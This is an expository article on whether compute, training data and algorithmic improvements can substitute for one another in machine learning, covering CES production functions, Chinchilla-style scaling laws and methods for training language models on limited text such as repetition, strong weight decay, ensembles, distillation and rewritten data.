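# Whether data, compute and algorithmic progress can replace one another in machine learning, and what this means for the pace of AI

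## Data, compute and algorithms as inputs, and what it means for one to replace another

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples or from trial and error, without a programmer writing out the rules. This takes data to learn from, computing power to process it, and an algorithm that determines how the program learns. Developers have increased or improved all three together, so it is hard to say what would happen if one stopped growing or improving. Progress in AI might stall, slow or continue much as before, depending on how well gains in the other two could make up for the shortfall. Economists have long studied the same problem for factories and farms, and recent work on the pace of AI uses their tools.

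### Models, tokens and training compute

A model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Large language models have billions of them. A language model reads text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and its basic task is to continue a text. Douglas and Verstyuk explain in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) that the model works through a body of text during training, and at each word the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable. The usual measure of the result is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

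Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, this is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words, needs about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Running the finished model takes fewer operations per token. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses the standard figure of 2 operations per parameter for each token.

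The number of tokens is one of the factors that determine compute in this formula, so compute and data are not independent inputs. A developer who wants to use more compute on a fixed stock of text has to enlarge the model or train on the same text again.

In this literature, "algorithm" broadly covers the design of the model, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the method for preparing its training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute is twice as efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two of the easier gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated passages from web text, and correcting the balance between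 model size and the amount of training text. The first could equally count as better data. The two inputs overlap, and many published figures for algorithmic progress include gains from both.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, divides "more data" into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of what the developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles for a model already trained on many. Quality means better demonstrations of skills already in the data, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a difficult mathematics problem. Coverage concerns knowledge or skills that the dataset lacks altogether. For instance, a collection of finished financial spreadsheets may contain no record of how an analyst builds one.

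These shortages need different remedies. Filtering out poor text raises quality but leaves less text. Training on the spreadsheets a second time gives the model more practice on finished spreadsheets but doesn't show it the steps of building one. The formula for training compute uses the number of tokens, which measures only quantity. A claim that compute can replace data is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these shortages the compute would relieve.

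The scarce input has also changed over time. *The dynamic forces shaping AI* (Cronin, 2016) listed four ingredients: data, compute, algorithms and the talent to put them together. Cronin considered large datasets the hardest to obtain. He regarded compute as a commodity, since a cloud machine that rented for about a dollar an hour would have ranked at or near the top of the world's supercomputers in the early 1990s. By his account, practitioners around 2000 relied more on secret algorithms for their advantage and did not appreciate how much data they would need. He expected the order to change again, and suggested that methods able to learn from fewer examples might be one cause.

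Ten years later the emphasis is different. In Hao and Merrill's model of a firm that trains language models, data is free and the firm pays only for compute, although one version caps the amount of data available. The zero price is a modelling convenience, not evidence about actual prices, but it would have looked odd next to Cronin's ranking.

### Equal output from different mixes

A production function gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Hao and Merrill start with a pizzeria, which turns ingredients, rent and labour into pizza. They then treat a language-model developer the same way, as turning parameters and training tokens into a model of a certain quality.

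Suppose a developer chooses a target model quality and plots every combination of two inputs, say compute and data, that would achieve it. These points form a curve that economists call an isoquant. Its slope at any point gives the extra compute needed to make up for losing a little data. If the curve is a straight line, this rate is constant, and the developer can keep replacing data with compute until no data remains. More often the curve bends, so that each further cut of the same size in data requires more extra compute than the last. In the extreme case the curve is L-shaped, and extra compute cannot make up for any shortage of data.

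The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures the curve's bend, and a high σ means that one input can easily replace the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs, moving along the curve, for each one per cent change in the rate of exchange between them. When data becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to data by σ per cent.

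This literature also uses "elasticity" on its own in a different sense, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the others held fixed. An input can have a large elasticity in this sense and still be easy to replace, or a small one and be very hard to do without.

### The CES formula and a worked example

The standard formula assumes that σ is the same everywhere, hence its name, constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

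Y = (s·K^ρ + (1−s)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K and L are the amounts of the two inputs, and s is the weight on K, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). Three values of ρ are useful reference points.

When ρ = 1, the formula becomes a weighted sum, Y = sK + (1−s)L. The inputs are then perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, and enough of one can replace the other completely. This is a strong assumption. Tadepalli points out that standard models of research, which add up all research effort into a single total, imply that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

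As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Y = K^s·L^(1−s), known as the Cobb–Douglas function. Output is zero if either input is missing. Otherwise, adding more of one input keeps raising output without limit, though by less and less.

As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ falls to 0 and output equals whichever input is smaller. In this case, called fixed proportions or the Leontief function, any surplus of one input adds nothing to output. Hao and Merrill adopt a version of it for parameters and tokens because it simplifies the algebra, though they calculate that a well-known fitted scaling law has a σ of about 0.76.

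Two inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1, which means the scarce one increasingly limits output as the other grows. When σ is above 1 they are gross substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

To see how much depends on this, let s be 0.5 and start with one unit of each input, so that output is also 1. The table gives the output as K grows and L stays fixed.

| K multiplied by | σ infinite | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
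|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | about 500 | about 32 | about 2 |

When K doubles, the highest result is only an eighth higher than the lowest, and ordinary measurement error could hide that difference. When K increases a thousandfold, they differ by a factor of 250. With σ at 0.5, output never reaches 2 however large K becomes, because the term containing K shrinks towards zero and the fixed L limits output.

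The same arithmetic applies to a shortage. If L falls by a quarter, keeping output at 1 requires K to rise to 1.25 with perfect substitutes, to 1.33 with σ at 1 and to 1.5 with σ at 0.5. These increases are all feasible and similar in size. If L falls by half, K must rise to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, and no amount of K is enough in the third.

Only large changes in the mix of inputs thus give much evidence about whether the inputs are complements. If compute and data grew roughly together in the past, the record contains few such changes. Formulas that fit it about equally well can then give very different forecasts for a future where only compute or only data keeps growing.

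Inputs can be complements even when the limit on output is far away. In the same example with σ at 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting output, which is beyond the range of most forecasts. Treating σ as constant is also an assumption made for convenience. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the ordinary elasticities in their own models may change as AI advances, so a relationship estimated over one range may not hold over the next.

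### Exchange in training and exchange in research

Arguments about the pace of AI often confuse two questions about whether compute can replace something else. The first is about a single training run, where the method is fixed, the developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of text, and the output is a model with a certain loss. The second is about research on better methods, where the inputs are researchers and the compute they use to test ideas, and the output is an improved algorithm.

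Cunningham and colleagues use separate production functions for these. In one, human labour and the capabilities of existing AI systems improve algorithmic efficiency. In the other, algorithmic efficiency and training compute produce new capabilities, with data as a further input in the fuller version of the model. Douglas and Verstyuk similarly distinguish scaling laws, which describe a specific model on a specific task, from their own production function, which relates the whole field's output to its total computing resources and number of researchers. They find similar exponents in the two settings, but note that it is unclear whether the values should agree.

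The word "compute" is also confusing because it covers several inputs. Tadepalli distinguishes the compute used to create a model, to run experiments and to run finished models as automated researchers. Each could become a bottleneck, and an estimate of σ for one is weak evidence about the others. A better model may require more text, but researchers can reuse the same text across experiments, so, as Forethought argues, running more experiments requires more compute but not more data.

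For research, the dispute is mainly about whether compute and people can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the CES formula to research compute and cognitive labour, and give the intuition for each side. More thought may save compute, since researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose better ones and run them at a smaller scale. But ideas eventually need testing, and some tests need a lot of compute however well they are planned. Whitfill and Wu fit the formula to company data in two ways and get opposite answers about whether labour can replace compute.

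The choice of formula can also fix in advance how easily one input replaces another. Douglas and Verstyuk use the Cobb–Douglas form, with a weight of 0.2 on computing resources and 0.8 on labour, and find that it tracks papers, patents and benchmark results reasonably well over five decades. But because that form sets σ to 1, the fit provides evidence about the weights and very little about whether researchers could make up for a severe shortage of compute.

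Research results in turn change how compute and data trade off in training. A developer that buys more compute because text is scarce moves along an existing curve, which shows the combinations of compute and data that produce the same quality. A better method shifts the curve, so that the same quality needs less compute, less data or both. Researchers call a method data-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given performance. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the usual term is sample efficiency.

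Some techniques are designed to use compute in place of data. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, singled out simulation, self-play and meta-learning. Simulation uses compute to run a virtual environment, which is less realistic than the physical world but avoids the expense of gathering experience there. Self-play uses compute to run contests between copies of the learner. This removes the need to collect human examples, but works only for tasks that can be represented as such contests. Meta-learning uses compute for an additional round of training that improves the learner itself, so that it needs fewer examples for later tasks.

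Hwang treats meta-learning as a less direct way to trade compute for data than simulation and self-play, because it reduces the need for data, while they produce a replacement for it. The form he had in mind, the automated design of model architectures, also does work that specialists would otherwise do by hand. Compute spent this way partly makes up for a shortage of researchers, so it is an example of substitution in research as much as in training.

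## What scaling laws say about trading compute for data

Researchers have measured how far a larger model can make up for less text within a single training run. They train many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's loss and fit a formula to the results. This formula, called a scaling law, predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. The curvature of its isoquants, the curves of equal loss, determines σ.

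### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The best-known early law came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss fell smoothly as either number grew. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that data was plentiful. The gains diminished if only one of the two grew. For a developer with a growing compute budget C, they recommended raising the number of parameters N in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of tokens D in proportion to C^0.27, so most of the extra compute would go into larger models.

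The field largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by using Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run, because it had a quarter of the parameters.

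The two teams disagreed partly because of the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast the parameters change during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for runs of every length, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made the shorter runs look worse than necessary. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies also attributed the disagreement to how parameters were counted and how the training procedure was tuned.

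Hoffmann and colleagues described their results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With α at 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about a fifth and leaves the data term unchanged.

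The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The corrected law is

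L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with a standard error of about 0.02 on each exponent. The correction changed the practical advice. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, and the corrected ones imply about 20. This agrees with Chinchilla itself and with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

### Splitting a compute budget

Since C is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can enlarge the model only by training on fewer tokens. To find the split with the lowest loss, substitute D = C/(6N) into the law and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

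αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by exactly as much as one per cent more data. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow with the square root of compute. A budget a hundred times larger then calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

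With the corrected constants and Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the formulas give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to Chinchilla. Gopher's size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Chinchilla's terms are 0.081 and 0.075, which add up to a smaller total for about the same compute.

### Parameters and data as gross complements

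The law turns into the CES formula in two steps. First subtract E from the loss, since a constant does not affect the shape of the isoquants. When α = β, the remainder is A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−α). Then raise it to the power −1/α, which gives a measure that rises as the model improves:

Y = (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−α))^(−1/α)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the CES function with ρ = −α. Since σ = 1/(1−ρ), substituting gives σ = 1/(1+α), which is about 0.75 when α is 0.34.

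When the exponents differ, σ varies along the curve. 1/σ is then a weighted average of 1+α, with weight proportional to βB/D^β, and 1+β, with weight proportional to αA/N^α. The weights are equal at the best split of a compute budget. σ always lies between 1/(1+α) and 1/(1+β).

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, July 2026) estimates α at 0.283 and β at 0.435, which puts σ between about 0.70 and 0.78. Hao and Merrill's figure of 0.76 matches Hoffmann's original exponents. All these estimates put σ below 1, which makes parameters and data gross complements.

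The choice of formula partly determines this conclusion. Any positive exponents give a σ below 1, so no fit of this law could make parameters and data gross substitutes. The fit only determines how far below 1 σ is. Diminishing returns alone don't show that the inputs are complements, because they also occur when σ is 1. The case for complements depends on loss levelling off when one input stays fixed while the other grows. Formulas with this property predict well. In tests by Videau and colleagues, the Chinchilla formula's predictions of loss for unseen runs within the tested range were off by about 0.8% on average.

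### Matching more compute with fixed data

For example, suppose a developer starts at the best split and runs out of new text. If α = β = 0.34, the size term and the data term are equal at that split. Setting each to 1 makes the loss above E equal to 2.

With ten times the compute and plenty of new text, the developer would multiply N and D by √10 each. Each term would fall to 10^(−0.17), or 0.676, for a total of 1.352. Without new text, the data term stays at 1, so the size term has to fall to 0.352 to reach the same total. The model would have to be 0.352^(−1/0.34), or about 21.5, times as large. Since D has not changed, compute would also rise about 21.5 times.

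With a hundred times the compute and plenty of text, the total would fall to 0.914. No model trained on the original text can match this, however large, because its loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, and the data term B/D^β alone is 1.

| Compute multiplied by, with data growing too | Compute multiplier for the same loss with data fixed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 21.5 |
| 30 | about 490 |
| 50 | about 35,000 |
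| 59 or more | impossible |

At first, making up for the shortage of text takes almost no extra compute, and a developer who only doubled its compute would hardly notice the shortage. The extra compute needed then rises steeply as the loss approaches the floor.

The position of the floor depends heavily on the exponents. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula errs by up to several per cent when a very large model trains on little text or a small model trains on a great deal. They improved the formula by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, k. This changes the loss each isoquant represents but not its shape, so σ still depends only on α and β. They fitted the new formula to 404 published runs (Farseer) and 134 runs of their own (SK-Grid).

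For any of these fits, if compute is first split in the best way between model size and data, enlarging the model alone could match the gain from multiplying compute by at most ((α+β)/α)^((α+β)/(αβ)). The table applies this formula to the published exponents.

| Fit | α | β | σ | Limit with data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.73–0.74 | about 56-fold |
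| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 0.70–0.78 | about 230-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.72–0.76 | about 93-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.61 | about 6-fold |

These limits are calculated, not observed. Each calculation implies that a limit exists, but the values differ by a factor of almost 40. A forecast that depends on when fixed data stops progress therefore requires much better estimates of the exponents than one that requires only that σ be below 1.

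### Small models trained on extra text

Developers often make the opposite exchange and train a small model on far more text than the best split would give it. Researchers call such models over-trained. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three examples from Meta. LLaMA-1 7B trained on about 143 tokens per parameter, LLaMA-2 7B on about 286 and LLaMA-3 8B on about 1,875, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

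The reason is that running the finished model also takes compute, which the rule of 20 tokens per parameter ignores. The rule only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. As *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains, a developer with a limited budget for running the model may do better with a smaller one that trains for longer. The developer then uses more data and training compute to save compute each time the model runs.

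In the illustration above, a model of half the best size needs about 2.5 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss, which takes 24% more training compute. It needs half the compute for each token it processes in use. Since training takes three times as many operations per token as running, the smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 1.4 times as many tokens in use as the best-size model was trained on. A model of a quarter of the best size needs 15 times the training tokens and 3.8 times the training compute, and it uses less compute overall after about 11 times the best-size model's training tokens. Below about 13% of the best size, no amount of training text is enough to reach the same loss.

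Over-training increases the demand for text. A developer that expects heavy use of its model wants much more data than the training optimum requires, so it can run short of text well before a developer that cares only about training cost. One consequence of that shortage is a larger model that costs more to run.

### Retrieval as a replacement for training text

A model can also use text retrieved when it answers a question. A program searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much training text retrieval could replace. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and built document stores of various sizes from the same source. They then compared the models' results on nine benchmarks of reasoning and factual knowledge,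 with and without the five best-matching passages for each question.

To express the benefit of retrieval in training tokens, they used a scaling law to calculate how much more training text the same model would have needed to reach the same loss on correct answers without retrieval. For models trained on more than about five tokens per parameter, each token in the store generally replaced several training tokens. With one stored token per parameter, the median gain was already 91% of the largest gain observed, and stores of up to 20 times that size added little.

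In models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text the model had already seen in training gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore came from using extra computation when answering a question to get more out of data the developer already had.

Its value as a replacement was limited in several ways:

- Retrieval could not effectively replace training text for models trained on fewer than about five tokens per parameter. The 95% confidence interval for this threshold runs from 2.9 to 6.4.
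- Heavily trained models had a favourable exchange rate but often little left to gain. When more training text barely lowers the loss, even a slight improvement from retrieval equals a large number of training tokens. The benefit per stored token had largely levelled off by 3 billion parameters.
- Better search queries helped on questions that depend on knowledge but changed little on other tasks. Singh and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks depend more on the model's ability to compute with information than on access to it.

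The exchange rate also counts only tokens of text, not the resources needed to store and search the documents or to process a longer input for every question.

### How far the laws can be trusted

Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. The largest model in the fit by Qin and colleagues had 600 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used models with up to 16 billion parameters in their main experiments, but could compare only Chinchilla and Gopher at a larger scale. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than their power law predicts.

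Within the tested range, the advice on splitting compute has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested changes to the original analysis and found that its conclusions still held. Predictions far outside that range are much less reliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that ordinary choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to different conclusions.

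Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much scaling-law fits to the same data can disagree. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits disagreed by factors of 14 to 146 on the compute needed to reach a target loss. Some of this disagreement arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of about 75.

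The recommended mix of parameters and data is similarly uncertain at large scale. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to 2 × 10²⁵ operations and obtained about 380 tokens per parameter. Their own formula, and estimates made without a formula, gave 20 to 40. On SK-Grid, their formula predicted that the best ratio would rise with compute, whereas on Farseer it fell.

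A small percentage error in loss can also mean a large percentage error in how much further the loss can fall. The corrected law puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor E. A 2% error in the total is about 0.04, or a quarter of that gap.

Loss is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Under the corrected law, Chinchilla's loss is only 1.3% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. It did worse than Gopher on four of 62 BIG-bench tasks. Qin and colleagues found a close relationship between loss and benchmark results across their models, which supports using loss to compare training methods at that scale. The retrieval experiments give reason not to rely on loss everywhere. In most of those tests, smaller and less trained models gained more in the probability they gave to the correct answer, while larger and more trained models gained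 more in the share of multiple-choice questions they answered correctly.

The laws also assume that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one pass through the data, so the floor in the worked example applies to text used only once. Repeating or rewriting text can lower that floor, and Qin and colleagues extend the law to cover both. A new training method may also change the exponents.

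## Spending extra compute on a fixed stock of text

A developer that has trained on all its text once can train on it again, rewrite it, or use a trained model to generate more. These methods use compute to produce derived data, meaning training data computed from existing data. How well compute can replace text depends on how far these methods lower the floor on loss and how much compute they need to do so.

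### How fast text and compute grow

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) starts from two estimates published in 2024. Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text, grows about fourfold. Under the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, four times the compute calls for twice the parameters and twice the tokens. A developer following that rule would want twice as much text every year, but web text takes about 23 years to double at its estimated growth rate.

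Developers could outpace this growth for a time because they started with a large reserve of unused text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that training sets would match the stock of public human-written text as early as 2026. The estimate projects a trend and covers only public text, so it doesn't directly measure how much text any developer has used.

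Researchers simulate a shortage of text by training on a small sample of web text, often 100 or 200 million tokens, with far more compute than usual. Since more text is in fact available, they can work out how much of it an ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. The data saving is this amount divided by the size of the sample. If the ordinary method needs a billion tokens to match a new method trained on 200 million, the saving is fivefold. The result depends on which ordinary method is used for comparison, and the studies below use different ones.

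### Repetition and overfitting

The simplest way to derive more training data from a fixed stock of text is to repeat it. The standard study of repetition is by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that, for their models and data, training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text, but the gains from more compute fell quickly after that.

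In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, further passes over the same text can become worthless but never do harm. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, however, its loss on new text fell over the first passes and then rose. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, and left most of the overfitted runs out when they fitted their formula.

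Even with the number of passes over the text tuned for each model size, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with the usual settings was about 3.75.

Later formulas include a penalty for overfitting. Baron and colleagues build on an earlier formula in which the penalty rises with the number of passes and the size of the model, and falls with the amount of text. They found that training recipes based on this formula can recommend a worse model for a larger compute budget. On 100 million tokens, that formula's recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations. A developer with more compute could avoid a worse model by leaving the excess unused, but the excess would then not replace any text.

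### Stronger weight decay

Methods that limit overfitting are called regularization. The most important here is weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly towards zero during training, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it away from zero. Developers commonly set its strength to 0.1, which suits models trained on each text once.

Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The best setting was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion, which is about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, every increase in model size improved the result. The losses followed the curve

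L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The first term is the asymptote, the loss that the curve approaches as the model grows without limit. They estimate that the ordinary recipe, with repetition but the usual weight decay, would need 2.29 times as much text to match it. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had already achieved a saving of 2.09 without any extrapolation. On the fitted curve it is only 0.04 above the asymptote, so enlarging a single model further would gain very little.

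The best strength of weight decay changes with scale. In Baron and colleagues' fitted rule, it rises by about 58% when the number of passes doubles and by about 32% when the model size doubles, but falls by about 45% when the amount of text doubles. Their tuned single models did much better than models with fixed settings, but at the largest budgets the loss began to rise again. The asymptote of 3.43 therefore holds only if developers can keep finding good settings for models much larger than any in the experiments.

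### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble combines several separately trained models by averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues trained each member on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the text. As they added members, the loss fell toward an asymptote, and the remaining gap shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of members. For members with 300 million parameters, the asymptote was 3.34, and an ensemble of three had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

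Kim and colleagues explain this with earlier theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li. Some data contains many features that are each enough for a correct prediction, and a single model tends to learn only one of them. Separately trained models happen to learn different ones, so averaging their predictions uses more of what the text contains. The best ensemble members are trained for more passes and with less weight decay than the best single models. These settings overfit each member a little more, but they lowered the asymptote from 3.34 to 3.27.

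If both the number and the size of the ensemble's members grow without limit, the estimated loss is 3.17, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 5.17-fold data saving. No one has trained a model that achieves this. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five members at each of four model sizes, then fitted another curve to the four asymptotes and used its asymptote as the estimate. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed 3.75-fold.

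This saving took a very large amount of compute for so little text. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's rule for choosing settings suggests, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations it would take to follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and train a model with 10 million parameters once on the same text.

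Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every member must process every token. Distillation reduces this compute by training a single smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger model or an ensemble, the teacher. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of this text and the original text. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of the same size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and took an eighth of the compute to run. A student also improved on a single teacher of its own size, as long as it trained on the original text as well as the teacher's output.

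The models with lower losses also did better on other tests. On three sets of science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble scored about 9% higher on average than the best model without strong regularization. Kim and colleagues also continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of this text averaged 40.6% on mathematics tests, whereas one model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

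Part of the reported 17.5-fold saving comes from better training settings. The model trained on the full text used settings from an earlier paper. On the 4-billion-token sample, those settings gave 30.6%. Reducing only the batch size, the amount of text used per parameter update, raised this to 34.5%.

### A benchmark with 100 million tokens

The Slowrun challenge fixes the training data at 100 million tokens of web text, sets no limit on compute, and awards the win to the lowest loss. Under these rules, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of about 12.9-fold with models of 1.8 billion parameters.

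One way to build a large ensemble is to save copies of a model during a single training run, instead of training every member from scratch. The learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and a copy is saved at the end of each cycle. The high learning rate at the start of the next cycle moves the parameters far enough that the copies differ and are worth combining. After the first few cycles, each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. A small sample of held-out text is used to set how much weight each copy receives in the average. Many of the chosen copies are not the best individually, but they correct errors that the others make.

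The saving is relative to a reference curve from nanochat, an openly available program for training small language models. The table shows how much fresh text nanochat would need to match each result. The first two rows come from applying the same interpolation to the losses Mandal and colleagues report for ordinary training.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Total passes | Loss | Equivalent on the nanochat curve |
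|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | about 230 million |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 | about 400 million |
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 997 million |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 1,196 million |
| q0, larger run | 960 | 2.987 | 1,287 million |

A single pass through the text, with no repetition, already counts as a 2.3-fold saving, so that part of Mandal and colleagues' 12.9-fold saving must come from differences in model design and training settings. An ordinary ensemble of eight models reaches about 10-fold, which accounts for most of the rest. Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold saving cannot be compared directly with the 12.9, because their baseline already repeats its text and has a tuned model size.

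The compute needed for further savings rises steeply. In the last two rows, almost four times as much training raised the saving only from 12.0 to 12.9. For a given model, 960 passes take 960 times the compute of a single pass. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that now has enough compute for one pass over its text would need about five years to have enough for 960.

### Masked text and diffusion models

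Another way to get more from each pass is to vary the model's input. A masked diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens rather than to continue a text from left to right, so each pass over the same text hides different tokens. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives this variation as a possible reason why diffusion works better than left-to-right training when text is repeated.

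Studies in 2025 found that diffusion models reached lower losses than ordinary language models when text was limited. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens and then strengthened the weight decay for both kinds of model. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. A diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound, so the remaining difference doesn't show that the ordinary model is better. But most of the earlier advantage of diffusion came from comparing it with poorly regularized ordinary models.

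Masking still has some value of its own. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with tokens hidden at random. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that at 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Each training step takes more compute, but running the finished model does not.

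### Rewritten and generated text

A language model can also rewrite the available documents in other words or formats. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) rewrote each document in a 200-million-token sample up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. They trained models with 300 million parameters on a mixture of real and rewritten text and tested them on ordinary web text. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much data. The loss had nearly levelled off at 32 versions, so more rewriting of this kind would probably add little.

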